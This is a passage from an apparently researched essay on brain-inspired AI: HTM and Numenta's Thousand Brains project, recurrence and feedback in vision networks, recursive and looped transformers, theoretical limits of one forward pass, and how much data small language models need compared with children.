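Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to determine how each weight contributed to it. HTM doesn't use backpropagation, because Hawkins and Ahmad required every learning rule to be local to a neuron, with no objective for the network as a whole. When a cell correctly predicts its own activity, it strengthens the synapses that led to the prediction and weakens inactive ones on the same dendrite. When a mini-column bursts, one of its cells forms synapses to cells that were active just before. The network has no separate training phase and adapts with each new input.

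Learning something new changes only a few synapses, which helps protect what the network has already learned, but a cell gets no signal about whether its prediction was useful for anything else. Backpropagation can train an early layer to extract whatever a later layer needs to answer a question, while HTM's rule can only make a cell better at predicting its own next input. This seems the most likely technical reason why HTM hasn't scaled, though it's hard to prove. In *A Deeper Look at Transformers*, a thread on Numenta's forum, one participant claims that no alternative to backpropagation has worked outside toy problems. HTM's record is consistent with that claim, though it is only a forum user's opinion.

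### How much hierarchy and feedback HTM has had

Numenta's first software, from the late 2000s, had a hierarchy of regions that passed messages up and down. Around 2010 the company replaced it with the algorithm described above, which kept the name "hierarchical temporal memory" but mostly ran as a single region. Cui and colleagues state that they "only consider a single region and ignore feedback connections".

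Hawkins and Ahmad propose that feedback from higher regions arrives at the dendrites farthest from the cell body and primes the cell in much the same way as signals from its neighbours. But the results of Cui and colleagues did not involve this feedback. Their network is recurrent, because the cells active at one step prime cells for the next, but these signals travel only between cells in the same layer.

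HTM's best-known results come from a system without the feedback that Byrnes and hogwash9 found missing in transformers. Any advantage the system showed must have come from something else, such as sparsity or local learning. The results are not evidence about whether feedback would have helped.

### Taxi passengers and anomalies

Cui and colleagues compared HTM with several forecasting methods, including long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, the leading recurrent networks of the time. One test was to predict the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead, using counts for each half hour. HTM learned from each record as it arrived, while the researchers retrained the LSTM networks at regular intervals on recent records.

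HTM was about as accurate as the best alternatives. It adapted quickly when the researchers altered the data so that weekdays had fewer passengers in the morning and more at night. An LSTM network with a long window takes a while to replace its old data, but shortening the window gives it less to learn from. HTM also didn't need its settings tuned to the task.

This is a respectable result for an algorithm that learns in one pass. But taxi demand is a single number with strong daily and weekly patterns, so predicting it well is little evidence that the algorithm could handle language. The comparison with LSTM networks also became less relevant, because transformers soon displaced them in language processing.

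Numenta also promoted HTM for detecting anomalies, since a burst of unpredicted activity can signal one. The company designed the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which contains 58 data series, such as machine temperatures and web traffic, and gives more credit for early detection. In 2017 Ahmad and colleagues reported that HTM scored 70.1 on this benchmark, where a perfect detector scores 100. That was only 0.2 points above the best rival entry.

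Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that this and other popular anomaly benchmarks were badly flawed. They found that many of the anomalies were trivial to detect and that some labels were wrong, so a lead of 0.2 points means very little. In the New York taxi data, for instance, they found public holidays that looked as unusual as the labelled events but had no label, so a detector that flags such a day loses points for a correct detection.

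### The Thousand Brains theory

Hawkins's later theory, presented in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), is about objects more than sequences. It builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the neocortex repeats one basic circuit, the cortical column. Ahmad estimates that a human brain has roughly 100,000 of these columns, with perhaps 50,000 neurons in each, so they are far larger than HTM's mini-columns. Hawkins proposes that each column learns complete models of objects from its own small share of sensory input, and that the columns then vote on which object is present.

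*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes AI systems built on this theory. The first is Monty, named after Mountcastle. Its basic unit, the learning module, does the job of a cortical column. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tests Monty's ability to recognise objects by moving a sensor over them.

The sensor detects only a small patch of the surface at a time. Software measures the patch's position, orientation, curvature and colour, and Monty stores this information at a point in a three-dimensional map of the object. When the sensor moves two centimetres to the left, Monty's position in the map moves by the same amount. After enough movement, the map contains the whole shape.

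To recognise an object, Monty keeps a large number of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, an orientation and a position on it. The first patch might fit the side of a mug or a soup can. Each movement shifts the position in every hypothesis, and Monty then compares the new patch with what each map contains there. A good match adds evidence and a mismatch in shape takes it away, but a mismatch in colour doesn't. Monty can also move the sensor to the place where its two best hypotheses differ most, which for a mug and a can is where the handle should be.

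Several modules can work together by voting. If one module infers that its sensor is on the rim of a mug, it uses the distance between its sensor and a second module's to work out where the second sensor should be on the same mug. The second module gains confidence only if its own hypotheses agree. With more modules, Monty needed fewer movements and was about as accurate.

### What Monty can recognise

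Leadholm and colleagues used 77 simulated household objects. In most experiments, Monty studied each object in 14 orientations. These are its results under increasingly difficult conditions:

| Test | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
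| Noise, new orientations and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty's training did not include these orientations, the noise or the recoloured objects. The result in the last row is especially impressive because many of the objects have similar shapes, and people struggle to tell them apart without their colours and labels.

They then compared Monty with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them much as language models process tokens. For this comparison, Monty's sensor could turn but not move around the object. After one view of each object, Monty correctly named about 50% of the objects in new orientations, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch. Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time. After eight views of each object, or 616 views in total, Monty reached 88%. The only vision transformer that learned to name the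 objects as efficiently as Monty had already trained on 14 million other pictures, and it was still worse at judging orientation.

In a test of forgetting, the systems learned the objects one at a time, without seeing the earlier ones again. Monty got only slightly worse as the number of objects grew, mostly because some of them look alike. The pre-trained vision transformer largely forgot the earlier objects.

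Monty also learned with about 528 million times fewer operations than the pre-trained vision transformer, and about 34,000 times fewer than the one trained from scratch. Nearly all of the larger figure comes from pre-training, which others can reuse for many tasks. If we count only the further training on the 77 objects, the gap is about 11,000 times.

### How much of this comes from the design

Monty's designers gave it much of what the vision transformer had to learn. Monty starts with three-dimensional space, rules for rotating objects and software that measures the direction and curvature of surfaces. The vision transformer also received depth information, but its pre-training used only colour pictures. Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty's task to that of a robot working out where it is on a map, a problem engineers had studied for decades without copying the neocortex. The results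 are therefore good evidence that the right inductive bias greatly reduces the data needed. They are weaker evidence that the neocortex works this way, and even weaker evidence that the same bias would help with language.

Monty also has an easier time remembering. During learning, the researchers tell it which object it is looking at and how the object is turned, and it starts a new map for each new object, so learning about a fork can't damage the map of a mug. Leadholm and colleagues reasonably reject the charge that Monty just uses more memory. They point out that it ended up with only about 4 million stored numbers, compared with 86 million weights in the vision transformer, and that earlier work avoided forgetting with fixed storage. But a vision transformer could also keep separate records, for example by storing a summary of each picture and comparing new pictures with the summaries.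 Comparing Monty with that system would better test whether its advantage depends on its design as a whole.

Separate maps also take more computation to search. The computation Monty needs to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, so going from 77 to 10,000 objects would multiply it by about 130. Leadholm and colleagues hope that later versions will merge similar maps and reuse parts of them.

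Such reuse would also bring Monty closer to continual learning in Byrnes's sense, where new concepts build on earlier ones. Monty's 77 objects don't depend on each other, so remembering them all doesn't show that it could learn a concept that builds on another, as eigenvectors build on matrices. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested objects made of other objects, things that move, or actions that change the world. They also tested Monty only on the 77 objects it had studied, so the results don't show whether it would recognise a mug of a different shape.

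The theory also holds that people use similar maps for all their concepts, including those of mathematics and society. Its account of general intelligence depends on this claim, which experiments with Monty haven't tested.

### Ahmad's case against transformers

On the Microsoft Research podcast in March 2026, Ahmad compared transformers unfavourably with a three-year-old, who is curious and constantly learning. He granted that they know more than any person and can do things that people find very difficult. His main objections were these:

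- A transformer makes each prediction from a single internal representation at the top of the network, while the neocortex has thousands of columns that build their own models and work in parallel.
- It learns from a fixed dataset. A brain chooses its next movement, which determines what it will sense next, so no dataset collected in advance can replace the world or a simulation of it.
- It doesn't keep learning, whereas people can update one belief without disturbing everything else they know. Ahmad cites a study of adult animals in which 30% of the synapses in one brain area disappeared every four days and new ones replaced them. The strong synapses mostly stayed, and he thinks the weak ones are guesses about what might be worth remembering.
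- It wastes energy. The neocortex has about 70 trillion synapses and runs on about 12 watts. Ahmad estimates that a transformer with as many weights would need about a megawatt, more than 80,000 times as much.

Hawkins, Leadholm and colleagues similarly argue that current AI lacks rapid learning, continual adaptation and structured models of the world. They say that people first learn about objects by moving and only later attach language to them.

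The objection about fixed datasets is weaker than it was. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, where a model's actions can affect what it sees next, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games by acting in them. The objection about continual learning still applies to models with frozen weights.

The comparison of energy use assumes that a synapse does about as much as a weight, but nobody knows whether it does. It also assumes that a transformer uses all its weights at once, which mixture-of-experts models don't do. Nicolò Fusi, a Microsoft researcher on the same podcast, objected that brains and transformers do different work. If you tell a transformer a password and then give it the whole *Odyssey*, it can still repeat the password, which most people would have forgotten. It can do this because it compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation.

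Numenta has also moved towards transformers. It has applied sparsity to them, and in 2023 it launched software for running language models on ordinary processors. Ahmad describes the company's current work as using the brain's efficiency to make AI more efficient. This work suggests that at least some ideas from the neocortex can improve transformers without replacing them. Numenta is selling what customers already use, which doesn't mean it has given up on its theory, and the Thousand Brains Project continues as a separate organisation.

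In a 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*, Byrnes agreed with Hawkins that the neocortex largely runs one general-purpose learning algorithm, but disputed much else, particularly the view that intelligent machines wouldn't threaten humanity's existence. Byrnes gives a larger role to older parts of the brain, which he thinks supply the motivations that steer what the neocortex learns. If he's right, even a perfect copy of the cortical algorithm would be only part of a brain-like AI. HTM's failure to scale therefore counts against Hawkins's version of the theory more than against Byrnes's.

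### Whether more money would have closed the gap

Supporters of HTM can point out that companies have spent many billions of dollars on transformers, while Numenta has been a small company with nothing like those resources. Graphics processors are also better suited to the large, dense multiplications that transformers need than to networks in which 98% of the units are inactive. Fusi thinks that recurrent networks could have learned much of what transformers learn, and that transformers won partly because they suited the available hardware. Ahmad says that building AI from cortical columns might require new hardware as well as new learning algorithms.

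However, transformers showed promise before they attracted billions of dollars in investment. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model in 12 hours on eight processors, which would have cost $480 even at $5 per processor-hour. The model did well at translation, a task many people cared about, and larger versions kept getting better. By 2017, Numenta had been working for 12 years and had no comparable result.

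If Monty really learns with tens of thousands of times less computation, lack of money is also a weaker excuse for not testing a much larger version, since a small team should be able to do so on one good computer. The project may lack people rather than processors, because each extension requires someone to work out what the cortex does and turn it into software. That would be a disadvantage compared with transformers, which can learn a new subject from more text without anyone designing a module for it.

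Another possible explanation is that Numenta didn't try very hard at language. A former member of its forum recalls in *A Deeper Look at Transformers* that between 2014 and 2016 Hawkins was "dead set against any direct modeling of language", which he considered too high-level to reveal much about neurons. This is one person's memory, but it fits what Numenta published. If it's accurate, the lack of language results is partly due to a lack of attempts, so it is weaker evidence that HTM couldn't have produced them.

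Lack of investment probably explains why nobody has built a very large HTM system, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the small ones haven't shown enough promise to attract investment. Researchers could help settle this with an inexpensive experiment that trains HTM networks of increasing size on ordinary text, trains small transformers with the same data and computation, and compares how fast their predictions improve. If HTM improved faster as the networks grew, it would deserve far more funding than it has had, even if its predictions were worse at first.

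## Feedback and recurrence: brain-inspired networks and looped transformers

The HTM results can't show whether feedback matters, because the version Numenta tested had none between regions. Other researchers have tested feedback more directly by timing the visual cortex's responses to hard pictures, building networks that pass signals in both directions, and running the same transformer layers repeatedly. Feedback and repetition usually help in these tests, but extra layers often help about as much.

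Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain that in a feedforward network, the number of processing steps between input and output is fixed and equals the number of areas. Lateral connections return an area's output to the same area at the next step, and feedback connections send it to a lower area. Either kind lets a network take more steps, so it can keep working on a picture that isn't changing.

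### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is an influential theory of what the downward signals in the cortex do. As Angelo Franciosini and colleagues summarise it in the abstracts of the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), each area predicts the activity of the area below and sends its prediction down. The prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and the lower area's actual activity, travels back up, and the higher area uses it to revise its prediction.

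Suppose the lower area's activity is 10 and the higher area predicts 6. The lower area sends the error of 4 to the higher area. If the higher area corrects half of each error, its next predictions are 8, 9 and 9.5. The network can also learn from these errors by changing its connections so that the first prediction is closer next time. In some versions of the theory, this learning approximates backpropagation using only signals available at each connection.

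*Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* reports recordings from the pathway that recognises objects, and they are consistent with errors passing up a hierarchy. This is only moderate support, because other kinds of circuit could also make the response to a still picture change over time.

### Pictures that take the brain longer

People and monkeys can recognise an object in about 200 milliseconds, which seems to leave little time for signals to loop back. Kar and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do, by showing 1,320 pictures to 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet, an eight-layer image network without feedback. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 of the pictures and about as well on another 149.

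Kar and colleagues then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the object-recognition pathway. They measured how long it took before the object could be identified from this activity as accurately as the monkeys identified it. The median was 115 milliseconds for the control pictures and 145 for the hard ones. Signals from both kinds of picture reached the area at the same time, so the delay didn't come from the eyes or the earlier stages responding late. AlexNet's top layer predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the early activity, but less than 20% of that in the later activity, when the objects in many of the hard pictures became identifiable.

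Another test followed the picture with a patterned image, which neuroscientists think interrupts recurrent processing. When the picture was on screen only briefly, the patterned image hurt performance more on hard pictures than on easy ones. At 267 milliseconds, the difference was gone.

These results make it likely that recurrence helps monkeys recognise hard pictures, though they don't show which connections are responsible. They also help the scaling side, because networks with more than 20 layers failed on fewer pictures than AlexNet and predicted the late brain activity better, although they had no recurrence either. A shallow recurrent network also predicted the late activity better. Kar and colleagues conclude that extra layers and recurrence are to some extent functionally equivalent, which supports the theory Byrnes mentioned in 2020 about why image networks need so many layers.

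Later comparisons disagree about how much recurrence adds. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues) tested variants of a compact network and found that recurrence was the main predictor of both accuracy and similarity to the brain. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with people on pictures cluttered, covered or scrambled in 16 ways. Accuracy depended mostly on a network's size. Recurrence brought networks closer to human performance, but no more than additional layers did, and larger recurrent networks were worse at reproducing the confusions people make.

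The two studies can be reconciled because recurrence is a good way to get more processing out of a network that has to stay shallow, but much of that advantage disappears if the network can have more layers. The limit on depth applies more to brains, which can't add areas to process a difficult photograph, than to artificial networks, which engineers can make deeper.

### Reading CAPTCHAs with top-down inference

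More layers might still be a wasteful substitute for feedback if they need far more training data. The best-known evidence for this comes from the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), which George and colleagues introduced in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017). Dileep George had previously worked with Hawkins, and their paper *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009) set out the mathematics of an early version of HTM that used message passing. In 2020 Byrnes cited George's approach as capturing an essential aspect of the neocortex.

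RCN represents an object's outline separately from its surface. Short line segments combine into corners, and corners combine into letters. Each part can shift or bend slightly, and lateral connections make neighbouring parts choose positions that join up into a continuous outline. To read an image, RCN does roughly this:

1. A fast forward pass finds letters that the marks in the image make likely.
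2. A backward pass starts from the strongest candidates and works out which marks each should have produced. Lateral messages settle where the parts go, which separates the letter from its background.
3. Candidates that claim the same marks compete, and the network looks for the combination that best explains the whole image.

The competition depends on a process called explaining away. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a small network in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*. Suppose three dots in a row are dark. Feature A would darken the first two, feature C the last two, and feature B all three. On the first pass, every feature looks likely because each has dark dots to support it. The features then send their predictions down. The network gives each feature a low prior probability, so B alone is a more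 likely explanation than A and C together. The next messages up therefore carry less evidence for A and C. A single forward pass through these connections would have left all three features active.

CAPTCHAs are the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs, and websites consider a type of CAPTCHA useless once a program can read 1% of them. Vicarious, the company where George built RCN, reported in *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) that RCN's accuracy was 66.6% on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo's version and 57.1% on PayPal's. Human accuracy on reCAPTCHA is 87.4%, according to Inside Science.

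Deep networks had already done better, with a Google team reporting 99.8% accuracy on the hardest reCAPTCHAs, but they typically trained on millions of examples. RCN's advantage was that it could learn from little data and cope with change. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat the leading deep networks with a 300th of the data. When George and colleagues moved the letters of a CAPTCHA further apart, which makes it easier for people to read, RCN still coped, but a deep network became much less accurate.

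How much of this came from feedback is unclear. Vicarious says RCN starts with "scaffolding", which includes separating outlines from surfaces and objects from backgrounds. As with Monty, these built-in assumptions may be much of the reason it needed less data. A network with the same scaffolding but no backward pass would have made a useful comparison.

RCN didn't spread, probably for several reasons. Its scaffolding suits letters better than fur, foliage or sentences. Its messages may have to be passed around many times, and in a network with loops they aren't guaranteed to produce the right answer. Like HTM, it is poorly suited to graphics processors. Other researchers had little to build on, since the public code listed by Ecosyste.ms is a two-level version for handwritten digits. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic later acquired the Vicarious business, and George moved to Google DeepMind.

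He has since used RCN mainly to explain the brain. *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model* (George, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the direct route between cortical areas carries a fast first impression, while a route through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, does the explaining away. The fast route could alert an animal to something unexpected before the slower one has finished. If this is right, the brain has something like a transformer's forward pass, plus a second process that corrects it.

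### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists have worked out some limits on what a transformer can do without such a second process. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published the central theorem in 2023. It makes three assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same however long the input is.
- The numbers inside the network have limited precision. For an input of *n* tokens, they have on the order of log *n* bits.
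- The transformer answers in one forward pass.

Under these assumptions, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of *n*. A gate can switch on based on how many of its inputs are on, for example when more than half are.

Suppose five people sit in five numbered seats and follow a list of swaps, each between two seats. The problem is to work out who ends up in seat 1. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that this problem is outside TC⁰. If they're right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

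The theorem doesn't rule out solving the problem with four seats, because that version is in TC⁰. Adding, multiplying and dividing long numbers are also in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain GPT-3's trouble with five-digit sums. It also doesn't predict the length at which a particular transformer will fail.

That length could be enormous, because a network can combine neighbouring instructions into one. For example, "Swap seats 1 and 2, then 2 and 3" has the same effect as a single rearrangement in which the person in seat 1 moves to seat 3, the person in seat 2 moves to seat 1 and the person in seat 3 moves to seat 2. The network can combine pairs like this all along the list at once, then combine the results in further rounds until one rearrangement is left. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take about 10 and a million take about 20. If each round needed three layers, 96 layers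 would allow 32 rounds, enough for 2³², or about 4 billion, swaps.

In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can track seats if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. With the same growth, transformers can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. In their experiments, the depth transformers needed to learn such tracking closely matched the theory.

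Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. Theorists know of no general way to find the output of a large logic circuit, where each gate depends on earlier ones, without working through the levels more or less in order. Nobody has shown whether Byrnes's chain of textbook concepts has a shortcut, like the seats example, or is more like the circuit.

Chain of thought removes much of the limit. A model that writes down the new seating after every swap has to apply only one swap per pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it may write first:

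| Tokens written before answering | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| A number that grows with the logarithm of the input length | Only slightly more than with none |
| A number proportional to the input length | Tracking five seats, or any other system with finitely many states, over inputs of any length |
| A number that grows as some power of the input length | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as some power of the input length |

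The last two results assume a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs. All of these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them. They refute the claim that a transformer with chain of thought can't in principle carry out long sequential reasoning, but they don't show that a given model reasons reliably. The models that made errors on the Tower of Hanoi could write tens of thousands of tokens.

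### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A model can also get more steps by running its layers again before it writes anything. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a brain-inspired network, HRM, that does this with 27 million weights and two modules, both small transformers. The fast module updates several times, then the slow one updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point. The design imitates the cortex, where higher areas seem to work on longer timescales than lower ones. With about 1,000 training examples per task, HRM did well on hard Sudoku puzzles, large mazes and ARC, with a reported score of about 40% on ARC version 1.

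ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles its developers hadn't seen, and HRM scored 32% on version 1 and 2% on version 2. In August 2025, ARC Prize also published an ablation, a test that removes or replaces parts of a system to see which ones matter. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about 5 points.

A less prominent part of HRM, the outer loop used in training, made a much larger difference. After each attempt, training corrects the weights, and HRM tries again from where it ended, up to 16 times. Training with this loop raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while replacing a single pass through a normal network with the two-speed hierarchy raised it only from about 36% to 39%.

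Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau took the simplification further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (2025). It has 7 million weights and uses a single two-layer network instead of separate fast and slow modules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), TRM keeps the question, a current answer and working notes as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 improvement steps. TRM scored 45% on ARC version 1 and 8% on version 2, better than HRM, with about a quarter as many weights.

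TRM is tiny only in its number of weights. In the standard settings, each improvement step runs the two layers 21 times, which is equivalent to 42 layers. Sixteen steps are therefore equivalent to 672 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes that sharing weights reduces their number but not the amount of sequential computation. On ARC, the usual procedure also runs the model on many altered copies of each puzzle, with the grid rotated or the colours swapped, and takes a vote among the answers.

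*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines where TRM's score comes from. Voting over 1,000 altered copies added about 11 points. TRM reached most of its final accuracy after the first improvement step. When the researchers replaced the label identifying the puzzle, accuracy fell to zero.

That last result matters because HRM and TRM train on the examples of the test puzzles beforehand and store what they learn about each puzzle under its label, so a new puzzle requires more training. A language model instead reads the examples as it solves the puzzle. HRM and TRM's approach is a legitimate way to solve ARC, and it resembles the brain in that the weights change. But its success is little evidence that recurrence helps a network work out a new rule without further training.

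HRM's gain on ARC came mainly from the training procedure, in which the network learns to improve its own attempts. The hierarchy contributed very little. Repetition was part of that procedure, but it seems to have mattered more during training than when the model answers. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that, according to later analyses, recurrence contributed more than hierarchy.

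Repetition matters more in Sudoku, which makes sense because filling one cell often depends on having filled another. TRM solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for HRM. Much of the improvement came from passing training corrections back through a whole cycle of updates instead of only the last ones. This makes TRM's training less biologically plausible than HRM's. HRM had used the shortcut partly because the brain is unlikely to send corrections back through a long series of earlier states.

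### Looped transformers for language

The same idea works in language models. In a looped transformer, the output of the upper layers goes back into the lower ones. This supplies the feedback that an ordinary forward pass lacks, and it can carry much more information per step than chain of thought.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights in 2025. It has two layers that read the input, four that repeat and two that produce the output, so 32 repetitions give it 132 layers of computation. More repetitions improved its answers, and hard problems benefited from more repetitions than easy ones did.

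Later that year a team led by researchers at ByteDance released Ouro, a family of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The team reported that its models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Since Ouro runs its layers four times, the larger model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10.4 billion weights. Looping therefore saved a lot of memory but not much computation. In controlled tests, looping helped models combine the facts they had, but not store more of them. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that a few layers repeated many times came close to a much deeper network on reasoning, though not on memorisation.

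This is better evidence for recurrence than HRM's ARC scores, because the models handle general text. But a looped transformer is still a transformer trained in the usual way, and its weights stay fixed when people use it. If a future system of this kind reached general intelligence, Byrnes would have been right to worry about the number of layers, but a small design change would have fixed that problem and left his worry about lasting concepts unresolved.

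### Resemblances between transformers and brains

Ordinary transformers may already do some of what the cortex does, in a different form. In 2020, Byrnes guessed that each layer of GPT-3 does roughly one round of exchanging predictions, which would mean that GPT-3 imitates the message-passing in RCN. Each layer makes a small adjustment to the numbers it receives, as late rounds of message-passing often do, and attention can pick out the few concepts that need to exchange messages. But Byrnes offered no measurements of GPT-3's activations to support the guess.

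A mathematical result from the same year goes further for a single operation. A Hopfield network is a model of memory in which a partial cue recovers a complete stored pattern. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the update rule of a modern version is essentially attention:

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = X\,\operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$$

Here ξ is the cue, the columns of X are the stored patterns, and a larger β puts more weight on the best match. Suppose the patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), the cue is (1, 1, 0, 0) and β is 1. The cue's dot products with the patterns are 2 and 0, so the mixing weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the result is (1, 0.76, 1, 0.76). This fills in the two missing entries. A second update gives (1, 0.91, 1, 0.91), which is closer to the first pattern. Byrnes told hogwash9 that this work seemed relevant to his guess, though he hadn't digested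 it yet.

In 2022 James Whittington and colleagues trained a transformer to predict what it would observe next as it moved around an environment. Some of its units came to behave like place cells and grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. This required replacing the usual encoding of a token's position with one that the network updates as it moves. The result therefore links a modified transformer mainly to the hippocampal system, not to the neocortex as a whole.

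Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in July 2026. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain share a workspace with limited capacity, and whatever enters it becomes available to all of them. A transformer's layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers at each position, so some similarity is almost built in. A limit on what gets shared would be a more informative similarity, because the basic design doesn't require one.

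These findings make it harder to argue that transformers can't do something merely because they lack the brain's wiring. But they are weak evidence that transformers and brains work alike overall, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same result. According to *Brain-AI convergence*, cells in the first visual area may respond to edges because of predictive coding, but a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures using few active units, can also explain this response. Finding edge detectors in a network therefore doesn't show which of these methods the brain uses. A match in one operation also doesn't show how the system learns, which is where Byrnes now sees the main difference.

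A resemblance is more useful when it predicts what changing the network will do. If layers really perform rounds of message-passing, running more of them should help until the messages settle and do no harm after that. Geiping and colleagues trained their model with varying numbers of repetitions, and it behaved roughly this way. Ouro was trained with four repetitions and generally got worse when run for more.

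## How much data learners need, and whether an inductive bias can be trained in

In 2020 Byrnes and hogwash9 agreed that transformers need a lot of data because their inductive biases don't suit what they have to learn. Transformers are trained on far more text than people encounter, but how much more they need varies greatly between skills. Experiments on combining familiar words in new ways show that a standard transformer can learn a useful bias from training, without having it built in.

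### Counting childhoods

Children hear very roughly 10 million words a year. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite an estimate of about 50 million by age five. *BabyBabelLM* (2026) puts the amount a person observes while acquiring a native language at the equivalent of 100 million English words, a total many children probably reach by early adolescence.

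Alibaba reports training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, count about 13 million tokens for every 10 million English words. At that rate, Qwen3 trained on about 28 trillion words, or 280,000 childhoods at 100 million words each. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to about 2,300 childhoods, so Qwen3 trained on about 120 times as much text as GPT-3 had five years earlier.

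This ratio doesn't measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different skills. Qwen3 handles over 100 languages and writes software, which no child does. The ratio also leaves out everything a child learns without words. Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have from text. In raw bits he may be right, but most of what the eyes send is predictable from the moment before, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason. The context in which a child hears words may matter more than the number of bits. For example, a toddler often hears "cup" while somebody is handing her one.

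### Language models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, gives models about as many words as a child gets. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers' larger corpus for 2025 includes 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Since 2025 the rules have also capped the total number of words a model sees in training, counting repeats, at ten times the track's limit.

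The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score around 90%. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best small model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 2025 models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens.

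So a transformer doesn't need anything like 280,000 childhoods to learn the core of English grammar. (GPT-BERT's own childhood was a little odd. A third of its text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, and the 2024 rules allowed unlimited repetition.)

The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the boy who is smiling can run" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. Children learn to do this even though they hear very few examples that would rule out moving the first verb, so many linguists conclude that they have an inborn bias towards grammatical structure. Models trained on 10 to 50 million words hardly beat chance on questions like this, and more data within that range didn't help.

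Another test measures the bias directly by training a model on examples that fit both a superficial rule (does "the" come before "a"?) and a grammatical one (does the main verb end in "-ing"?), then checking which rule the model uses on examples where they disagree. Most entries in the first BabyLM round used the superficial rule, but the winner of the 100-million-word track leaned slightly towards the grammatical one. This is fairly direct evidence that transformers have the wrong bias for language when data are scarce. Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from these models don't settle whether grammar can be learned without inborn, language-specific biases. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) finds that such models do learn a wide range of constructions, including some that look identical on the surface, so the failure isn't general.

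Language models trained on little text find common sense harder than grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. On questions about everyday physical actions, these models scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored between 17% and 29% on questions about what a box contains after objects have moved in and out of it. A child learns such things by handling objects, so these scores may reflect missing experience more than a poor architecture.

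The small models also mostly lack few-shot learning. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing some of their tests with prompts, but found that the models had too little data for robust in-context learning. Ten passes through 100 million words is about 1.3 billion tokens, whereas induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues tracked. This is a problem for hogwash9's argument that few-shot learning makes later learning efficient, because with ordinary training, few-shot learning itself seems to take more text than a child ever hears.

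### What made the small models better

If transformers are inefficient because their training is unlike childhood, making it more like childhood should help. So far it mostly hasn't:

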